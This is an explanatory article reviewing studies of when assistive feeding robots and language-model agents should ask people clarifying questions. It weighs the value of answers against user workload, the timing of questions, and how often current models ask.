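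Suppose $G$ is the amount by which the optimistic estimate for the second-best motion exceeds a pessimistic estimate for the best one, and $w$ is 2. A question asked now adds 0.10 to a starting workload of 0.10, so the predicted workload is 0.20 and the robot asks only if $G$ exceeds 0.40. If it has asked two other questions in the past minute and each still adds 0.07, the predicted workload is 0.34 and $G$ must exceed 0.68.

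| Food | Best motion | Second-best motion | Gap | No recent questions | Two recent questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cantaloupe (familiar) | 0.90 ± 0.05 | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.05 | Act | Act |
| Banana (unfamiliar) | 0.50 ± 0.30 | 0.45 ± 0.30 | 0.55 | Ask | Act |

The robot is equally unsure about the banana in both cases, but after two questions it tries the best motion without asking. That is sensible if the worst outcome is a dropped piece of banana. But the rule is based only on the current choice, so the robot won't save a question for a harder food later in the meal.

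### Putting a number on effort

To fit the workload model, the researchers ran an online study with 89 people without mobility limitations, 14 people with mobility limitations, and 3 occupational therapists who simulated such limitations. Participants answered questions a feeding robot might ask, such as identifying a fruit from a list, drawing a box around a carrot, or explaining how they would skewer something. They then rated their workload on a modified version of the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. The workload score weighted mental demand and effort at 0.4 each and feeling rushed at 0.2.

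The average score was 0.36 for people without limitations and 0.40 for the other group. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group. Predictions were rough even from the better models, which had a typical error of about 0.24 for people without limitations, compared with 0.31 for a model that always predicted the average.

Models that used the last ten seconds of history predicted workload about as well as models that used the last five minutes. Either the burden of a question fades quickly or the ratings were too noisy to show it building up. In the models for the simulator, the researchers required every recent question to raise the predicted workload, so the rising workload from repeated questions is partly an assumption.

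### Never, sometimes or always asking

The researchers first compared methods in a simulator based on recorded attempts to pick up 16 foods, with banana and carrot kept for the final test. They scored each method by

$$w_{\text{task}} \times (\text{average success per attempt}) - (1 - w_{\text{task}}) \times (\text{rise in workload}).$$

With $w_{\text{task}} = 0.7$, the scores depended on whose ratings the workload model used:

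| Source of workload ratings | Never ask | Always ask | LinUCB-QG | Foods LinUCB-QG asked about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People without limitations | 0.354 | 0.591 | 0.593 | 87% |
| People with limitations and therapists | 0.354 | 0.359 | 0.342 | 33% |
| Everyone | 0.343 | 0.359 | 0.376 | 67% |

The robot asked much less when the ratings implied that questions were more tiring. But its advantage was tiny or absent, and each figure averages only three runs that varied considerably. The choice of $w_{\text{task}}$ mattered far more. With everyone's ratings and a weight of 0.2, never asking scored 0.429 and always asking scored −0.255. With a weight of 0.9, always asking was best at 0.604.

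The robot's score also depends on whose effort the researchers measure. In another test, they scored the robot using ratings from the group with limitations and the therapists. With $w_{\text{task}} = 0.4$, a robot that had learned about workload only from people without limitations scored 0.269, while one that had learned from everyone scored 0.373.

Evidence from a real robot is stronger. Eighteen people without mobility limitations and one 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis tried all three methods. With each method, the robot went through banana, carrot and cantaloupe twice, making up to three attempts to pick up each food. Participants answered its questions aloud.

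| Average result | Never ask | LinUCB-QG | Always ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foods picked up, out of three | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Questions per three foods | 0 | 1.74 | 3 |
| Change in workload score | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

Compared with never asking, LinUCB-QG picked up 0.30 more foods per question. Always asking gained only 0.12 more foods for each additional question, although each of those questions added about as much workload. In most trials LinUCB-QG asked about the banana and handled the other foods alone, so it largely asked where an answer helped most.

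The participant with multiple sclerosis gave low effort ratings to all three methods. The researchers suggest that the questions were simple and that this person was used to asking for help every day. One person's ratings can't overturn the online study's findings, but they show that a group average may misjudge how much effort a question takes for an individual. Monitoring each person's brain activity might give a better estimate, but the same participant said that wearing the equipment would be stressful.

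### When not asking also takes effort

A robot can fail to pick up food because it misidentified the food, looked in the wrong place, chose the wrong technique or aimed badly. Banerjee, Palempalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Confidence-Aware Failure Recovery Framework for Modular Robot Policies*, describe a later Cornell system that first selects which of these four parts to ask about and then decides whether the question is worthwhile. If $c_i$ is the robot's confidence in part $i$, $c_{\text{expert}}$ its confidence in the person's answer and $q_i$ the predicted workload, it stops asking when

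$$c_{\text{expert}} - c_i < \lambda q_i.$$

Suppose the person is always right, $\lambda$ is 1 and a question has a workload of 0.32. The robot will ask about a part if its confidence in that part is 0.1, but not if it is 0.9.

A robot that always asks about the part it is least certain of can waste the user's effort, because that part may be working properly and may also need the most laborious answer, such as a drawing. In simulations, a method that weighed confidence against workload recovered from failures more often than one that used confidence alone, especially when some questions took much more work to answer than others.

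Ten people then used the real robot while wearing resistance bands to imitate limited mobility. They rated selective asking as less demanding than constant asking and more successful than never asking. With ten more people and a deliberately faulty food detector, the method also did better than asking about the least certain part.

Banerjee and colleagues also took the robot to the homes of two people who need help with eating, a woman with multiple sclerosis and a man with a spinal cord injury. Both were most satisfied when it asked selectively. One said that answering a few more questions on a tablet took little extra effort, though a voice interface would have been better. The other found it frustrating to wait while the robot moved, and the wait was longer when it kept failing.

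The second comment suggests that failed attempts also add to the user's workload, which a model of questions alone leaves out. If answering a question adds 0.2 to someone's workload and sitting through a failed attempt adds 0.1, a question that prevents two failures adds no workload overall. A robot that counts only the effort of answering will ask too rarely.

### Questions the robot doesn't need

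A question can even be welcome. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Failure Recovery*, point out that someone whom a robot feeds continuously may become a passive observer of their own meal. Their robot estimates the person's engagement $g$, which rises with questions and fades between them. Planning several steps ahead, it chooses questions to keep the total of

$$(g_{\text{des}} - g)^2 + \lambda_w \big[\max(0, WL - \tau)\big]^2$$

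as low as possible, where $g_{\text{des}}$ is the engagement the person wants and $\tau$ is the highest workload they will accept. The robot must ask for help if it has low confidence and no retries left. Otherwise it can act alone or ask any relevant question, including one that won't help it, such as what shape a piece of food is.

Ten people aged 19 to 29 compared this robot with one that used a version of the LinUCB-QG rule. All ten found the workload acceptable with both robots, and nine preferred this one, although about 52% of its questions had no effect on what it did. The value-of-information rule would give those questions a value of zero, so it leaves out something these participants apparently liked.

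The result may not carry over to daily life. Each session covered only ten pieces of food, and nobody in the study had a mobility limitation. In one session, the person first requested engagement of 0.8 and lowered the target twice before the end, so people's willingness to answer questions may decline within a single meal. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that people may believe an unnecessary question affects the task.

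### Mistakes that another attempt can't fix

The feeding robots can usually retry after a failure, and LinUCB-QG's score for an attempt can't fall below 0, so the worst mistake it can represent is a missed bite. Suppose a salad contains walnuts and the person is allergic to them. If the robot has picked up walnuts many times, its performance gap is small, so it doesn't ask. The calculation leaves out the danger because the robot has no option to withhold the walnut. For the robot to ask about allergies, designers would have to add that option and an estimate of the harm.

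Short sessions are another limitation. At 1.74 questions for every three foods, a meal of 30 mouthfuls would involve about 17 questions, and three meals a day about 52. A robot that learned from the answers would ask fewer as foods became familiar, but these studies didn't test how people would feel about its questions after a week. The robot would also still encounter rare foods, and by then the person might be tired of answering.

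The person being fed is also always at the table. The workload model can account for someone who is busy with another task, but the researchers set it to assume no distraction in the feeding experiments. Their measurements therefore provide little evidence about interrupting someone at work or asking, before a meal, about foods that may never be served.

### What people ask when they are learning a task

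Human learners provide some evidence about asking in advance. In *Task Matters*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2025) paired 14 people who knew how to organize a fridge and mix cocktails with 14 learners who were less familiar with both. The learners had to do each task the way their partner liked, and could learn those preferences only by asking.

The researchers' classification allows for 616 kinds of question, but learners used only 21 for the fridge and 30 for the cocktails. Fridge questions were mostly about where things should go and what the partner preferred. Cocktail questions also covered preferences, but more of them concerned quantities, ingredients and the order of steps.

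| When learners asked about preferences | Fridge | Cocktail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start, before mostly practical questions | 9 | 2 |
| Throughout the task | 3 | 10 |
| Never | 2 | 2 |

This difference makes sense if learners ask early when one answer will guide many later decisions. Knowing how someone groups their food helps with every item that goes into the fridge. With a cocktail, some preferences are easier to ask about once there is something to taste. But every pair did the fridge first, so some of the difference could come from practice or from what learners already knew about their partner. Hu and colleagues used only one task of each type and didn't measure how useful the questions were.

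Learners also had little reason to limit their questions, since their partner was there to answer them. In one example from the study, a learner could ask where to put the milk when it doesn't fit. A learner could also ask before the problem arises, "What should I do if the left side is full?" There is little need to ask that early while the partner is standing beside the fridge, but it would be a good question if the partner were about to leave.

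## Language-model agents that must choose when to ask

A language model can ask anything it can put into words, as could the people learning to mix cocktails. The difficulty is deciding which questions are worth someone's time. In *Assistance with Large Language Models*, Krasheninnikov and co-authors (2022) made an early attempt to apply the assistance idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They trained it on example conversations to answer clear questions directly, to ask what the person meant by vague ones, and to use the reply. It answered more accurately than a version that couldn't ask. But because it learned by imitation, it asked when a question resembled the vague ones in its examples, without comparing the value of the person's reply with the effort of giving it.

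### Estimating the value of an answer

Dong and colleagues have a language model make that comparison during the conversation, without any extra training. The model itself estimates the probabilities and predicts the answers that the value-of-information rule needs:

1. It reads the conversation so far and gives a probability to each possibility, such as each disease a patient might have.
2. It writes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no.
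3. For each question, it predicts what the person would answer if each possibility were true. This also gives the overall chance of hearing each answer.
4. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation, estimates the probabilities again, and works out how good its best action would then be.
5. It asks the best question and returns to step 1, or acts if no answer is worth the penalty.

The study tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In the first, the agent guessed which of 100 animals the other player had in mind, for a reward of 1. In the second, it chose one of 15 diseases after questioning a patient, for a reward of 10. In the third, it predicted a user's next choice between flights from five past choices. In the fourth, it shopped online from a vague request, such as one that asked for a t-shirt without specifying colour, size or brand.

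The table gives GPT-4.1's reward minus its penalties when each question carried a penalty of 0.05. The column for guessing combines ten animal games with one diagnosis. For the agents that needed tuning, it gives the result of whichever setting did best:

| When the agent asked | Guessing | Flights | Shopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| A fixed number of times | 8.30 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
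| When it felt unsure | 2.89 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Until its stated confidence passed a threshold | 7.84 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| When an answer seemed worth the penalty | 9.07 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Dong and colleagues report that their method, which needed no tuning, matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the shopping task, answers improved the purchases too little to justify the penalty for asking, so the agent that never asked did best.

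The method did badly when the penalty for asking was high. With a penalty of 0.2, Gemini scored −0.96 on the guessing tasks, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The agent asks only when it expects a net gain, so with accurate probabilities it would have done at least as well on average as one that never asked. Gemini must therefore have overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

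The agent also looks only one question ahead, which should have been a serious handicap in the animal game. If all 100 animals are equally likely, one yes-or-no answer raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. That gain of 0.01 is less than the 0.05 penalty per question, so an agent that applied the rule exactly would stop before its first question, even though seven well-chosen questions could identify the animal for a total penalty of 0.35. GPT-4.1 instead asked 11.5 questions on average and guessed correctly 74% of the time, presumably because it overestimated the value of early answers. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the agent works, but weaker evidence for its formula.

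### Do higher stakes lead to more questions?

Dong and colleagues describe one case in which the agent asked several more questions about a disease than an agent with a confidence threshold did, and fewer about an animal. The averages are less clear:

| Model | Penalty per question | Questions per animal | Questions per diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.01 | 11.8 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.05 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
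| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.01 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.05 | 4.2 | 7.0 |

GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions in the high-stakes task, but that task had only 15 possible diseases, while the other had 100 possible animals. The agents' responses to a higher penalty are more informative. Gemini halved its questions about animals and kept nearly all its questions about diseases, which is the correct response under the rule when the disease task matters ten times as much. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour in either task.

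This agent could also miss a rare disease because of how its questions are generated. In the medical task, the model is instructed to write five questions that each roughly halve the number of possible diseases. A question that checks for one rare and deadly disease divides the list very unevenly, so the model may never propose it, and the agent can ask only questions the model has proposed. Every correct diagnosis also earned the same reward, so the agent had no reason to rule out the deadliest disease first.

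### Questions that divide the possible solutions

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, choose questions by information gain instead. In one of their examples, a user wants a program that searches for an item in a list. The program might return the item's position or just true or false, and the user hasn't mentioned what should happen if the item is missing or appears twice. The language model writes a sample of programs that fit the request, proposes several questions, and works out which answer each program implies. If answer $a$ fits a share $p_a$ of the programs, the question scores

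$$-\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a.$$

A yes-or-no question that splits 20 programs into two groups of ten scores 1 bit, while one that separates a single program from the other 19 scores 0.29 bits.

This treats all the programs as equally likely. A language model's own probabilities reflect what people usually want, which may not be what this user wants. In a ten-question version of the animal game, equal probabilities worked better than the model's own, and better than letting the model pick a question without considering a sample of animals.

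For programming, each question was a test case. The agent either proposed an input and the user supplied the correct output, or it proposed both and the user confirmed or rejected them. The agent's programs were more accurate after four test cases chosen by information gain than after four that the model wrote directly, although the difference was smaller for stronger models. Kobalczyk and colleagues don't address when to stop asking, so their method helps an agent choose a question but not decide whether to ask one.

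Questions about rare situations come up naturally in programming. Most candidate programs agree about ordinary inputs, so the inputs that divide them are often unusual, such as an empty list. The user can say how the program should handle such an input before anyone runs it. But information gain doesn't account for the stakes here either, and a question's score also depends on which programs are sampled. If one possible program in 100 handles an unusual input differently, there is an 82% chance that 20 sampled programs will all handle it the same way, and a question about it will then score zero.

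### When an answer still helps

An agent with a long task can ask before it starts or partway through. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much the timing matters. They used 84 tasks from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a collection of requests with details deleted. The researchers inserted the missing detail as a user message after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the actions the task normally takes; the agents could not ask for it themselves. They also ran each task with the complete request and with the detail never supplied. With four models and three attempts per condition, this came to more than 6,000 runs.

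Gulati and colleagues expected late answers to be worth less because the agent would already have acted on a guess. If $C(t)$ is the share of its actions up to time $t$ that depended on the missing detail, their model puts a limit on the value of an answer at that time:

$$\text{VoI}(t) \le \text{VoI}(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big).$$

If six of the first ten actions depended on the detail, an answer after the tenth is worth at most 40% of its value at the start. They predicted that $C(t)$ would rise fastest when the goal was missing, such as whether the user wanted a spreadsheet file or another format, and more slowly when an input was missing, such as the location of some data, because the agent can look for that itself.

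The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool-use tasks involve real software services, and the code-repair tasks involve real bugs.

| Task and missing detail | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Tool use, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
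| Code repair, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Code repair, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the task, while information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. The tool-use results clearly support asking about the goal early, since an answer raised success by 38 percentage points when it came 10% of the way through the task but by only 10 points at 30%. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the best time to ask about the goal was before the agent started or just after its first action or two.

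The evidence that questions about inputs can wait is much weaker. In the same tasks, the benefit of knowing the input fell from 13 points at 10% to 3 points, or about one case out of 28, at 30% and 50%. Goals and inputs therefore lost a similar share of their value by 30%. In code repair, both kinds of answer still helped at 90%, probably because an agent can rewrite its earlier code. A third set of tasks, which imitated office work, was so difficult that timing made little visible difference.

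Late answers also led to wasted work. In the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that an agent with the complete request wouldn't have taken rose from 0% when the answer came at 10% to about 22% when it came at 90%. Some of those actions may still have been useful, such as looking through a database to learn what it contained.

An agent that asks on demand needs to ask before it makes the first choice that depends on the answer. When the goal is missing, that choice is often its first action. With a rare situation, the choice may come long before the problem becomes visible. Suppose an agent moving customer records to a new system decides at step 5 to store one address for each customer, then finds a customer with two at step 60. It has waited until the situation arose, as the kitchen robot did with the worms, but 55 steps of work may now depend on a bad guess.

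Asking at step 5 would mean asking about a customer who might not exist. The agent could instead search the old records for second addresses before it decides. It would be checking ahead, like the robot that checked the apples before its owner left for work, and checking ahead is usually much easier with software.

### How often models ask in tests

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask questions during office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through, which is far too late to ask about a missing goal. The researchers had warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it, so these figures don't measure unprompted behaviour.

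Asking more questions didn't guarantee better results. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions and Claude in 11%. Claude may have asked better questions, or it may be better at this kind of task.

Pu and colleagues had earlier given five models a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model used it:

| Model | Tool use | Office work | Code repair |
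| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 79% of attempts at office work in this study, but in 23% of Gulati and colleagues' sessions. Both teams took their tasks from the same collection, but the exact tasks and instructions differed, which was apparently enough to change the rate more than threefold. A single rate is therefore a poor measure of a model's willingness to ask.

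In the tool-use tasks, being able to ask the user questions raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 47% to 78%, compared with 100% on the complete requests. In code repair, it raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91% but made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely asked and succeeded in 79% of cases either way. A language model acting as judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything.

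The models ask fewer questions when the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was either sitting beside it waiting to help or a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. The extra 142 questions raised its average task progress by 8.9 percentage points. The model also took account of how much it needed the answer. It asked the waiting user about one question per attempt when it couldn't do the task without the missing detail, but asked the executive only 0.22 questions per attempt when it could manage without it.

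This suggests that a designer can use a one-sentence instruction to change how a model weighs an interruption, without fitting numbers to people's effort. However, the executive's instruction specified the kind of failure that would justify a question, and a designer has to know which failures matter to write such an instruction.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, came closer to measuring what models do without a hint. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. No model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. When the researchers asked the same models whether each question was ambiguous, most identified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Giving the models Wikipedia passages made them more accurate but even less likely to ask.

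The models seem to recognize many ambiguities that they don't mention. But most of them also mislabeled many clear questions as ambiguous, so part of this recognition is a readiness to call anything ambiguous. Not asking may also be reasonable here, since someone who gets the wrong actress can easily correct the model. The models were also old; the newest was GPT-4.1, from 2025. The study is therefore better evidence of a gap between judging a question ambiguous and asking about it than of how often current agents ask.

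### Questions from a deployed coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, including many with its programming agent, Claude Code. Cosmic, a software company, reports that in Anthropic's results, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. The comparison is based on 500,000 interactive sessions, according to a caption that MarketNews reproduced.

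These rates are much higher than Su and Cardie's 5%, but they describe a different situation. People using Claude Code interactively are often at the keyboard, so a question delays them less than it would someone who had left an agent to work alone. The rates also aren't comparable with those from Pu and colleagues, who counted whole attempts rather than turns. An agent that asked at random in 16.4% of turns would ask at least once in 83% of ten-turn sessions.

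Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents* reports that Claude stopped most often to have the user choose between approaches (35% of cases), to gather diagnostic information (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%). These figures don't show how many of the questions were worth asking.

### Rewarding useful questions

Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, created a task called Ask-to-Act for a simulated household robot. Someone asks the robot to bring "the cup" and put it on the coffee table, but the house contains two red cups, a white one and two green ones. The robot sees only what its camera shows, so it must explore to discover that there is more than one cup. It can then ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size. Learning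 that the cup is green and on the kitchen counter may be enough to identify it.

The researchers trained the robot by reinforcement learning. For each task, a separate language model received a full description of the house and the object the person wanted. It listed the steps the robot should complete and all the shortest series of questions that would identify the object. The robot earned rewards for completing the steps and for asking useful questions.

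The trained agent beat every alternative, including GPT-4o without special training, by 40.3% in success rate in unfamiliar homes. The margin was 19.1% when the tasks also involved new kinds of ambiguity, such as more similar objects to tell apart. Success also rose as the researchers allowed more questions.

A robot rewarded only for completing steps did little better than chance, but Nguyen and colleagues' navigation agent learned to ask from its results alone. Learning to ask may have been easier for the navigation agent because nearly any request for directions helped it, whereas the robot had to find a sequence of questions that singled out one object.

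The reward for questions has a drawback in rare situations, because the robot learns to ask about ambiguities that the language model listed during training. If the cup is cracked or someone is drinking from it, none of the listed questions covers the problem.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used a similar approach for software repair, where agents often receive incomplete bug reports. They removed different kinds of information from 700 reports and measured how each kind affected an agent's success, using a method based on Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among several causes. Error messages and similar details about the failure mattered most. Information about software versions and settings ranked third, although it was missing from only 3% of the most incomplete reports they studied. The estimates were uncertain enough that this ranking could change with more data.

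They then trained a fairly small language model to write questions, with a reward that averaged four scores:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{specific}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{relevant}}\big).$$

The scores measure whether the bug report already contains the answers, whether the questions are specific to the bug, whether the user could answer them, and how much that kind of information affects success. A set of questions that does badly enough on an early score gets no reward, so the model can't make up for obvious questions by asking about important topics.

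| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Average questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete report | 41.6% | – |

The trained model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The simulated user could answer only about 37% of either model's questions, so the trained model asked roughly one answerable question per bug. The reward for answerable questions was still essential, because without it the agent fixed only 24.4% of bugs, barely more than when it asked no questions. The researchers attribute this to useless questions cluttering the information the agent worked from.

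An agent should sometimes ask about a detail that is rarely missing, as the importance of version details shows. The agent can see whether a report includes the version. Once it knows the version is absent, the 3% chance of that no longer matters, whereas an agent that asks about a future event in advance still has to allow for the event's low probability.

### Deleted details and rare situations

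Most of these studies start with a complete task and delete ordinary information from it. In Pu and colleagues' collection, a language model finds the details in a request and ranks them for deletion by

$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

Criticality is how likely the agent is to fail without the detail, and guessability is how easily it could infer the detail. The researchers then run agents on the shortened request to check whether the deletion matters. The formula doesn't include the chance that the relevant situation will arise, because the detail concerns the task the agent is already doing.

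In a rare situation, an agent may need to ask a question even when the request is complete. For example, a person might tell it to "delete every account that nobody has used for a year" when one of the 40,000 accounts is evidence in a lawsuit. The agent has to notice this fact about the account, which it can't learn by rereading the instruction, and realize that the person would want to know.

The wording of a request affects how well agents notice even ordinary gaps. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for agents than a deleted detail, because they often confidently assumed the wrong meaning. The instruction about unused accounts could cause the same problem, since it gives the agent a clear rule for a case its author never considered.

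These tests can even count a good question about a rare situation as a mistake. Pu and colleagues' simulated user answers questions about the deleted details and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count a question as answerable only if the complete bug report contains the answer. An agent that asked in advance what to do about accounts involved in a lawsuit would get no useful reply in either test, and training on these scores would discourage it from asking. It is usually right to discourage such questions, but the training would do so just as strongly when a mistake could lose the company its case.

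Gulati and colleagues and Pu and colleagues also count a task as a success if any of three attempts works, which hides occasional disasters. An agent with a 50% chance of handling an account correctly would pass this test 87.5% of the time. But if a wrong deletion is permanent, the agent needs to be right every time, and it would be right in all three attempts only 12.5% of the time.

Some of the findings probably apply to rare situations too. An agent that acts on a guess before it asks will lose work however rare the missing information is, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to the busy executive suggests that models can consider how disruptive an interruption would be. It is harder to predict how often an agent would notice a rare situation. A model that fails to ask about a detail it needs on every attempt might also fail to ask about one account in 40,000, although a warning attached to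 that account could be easier to notice than a missing phrase.

A direct test would give the agent a complete request and put the unusual fact in its environment. For example, researchers could ask an agent to delete accounts, hide one protected account among thousands in some runs and none in others, and count wrong deletions and needless questions separately. Pu and colleagues plan to add ambiguity in the environment to their tasks.
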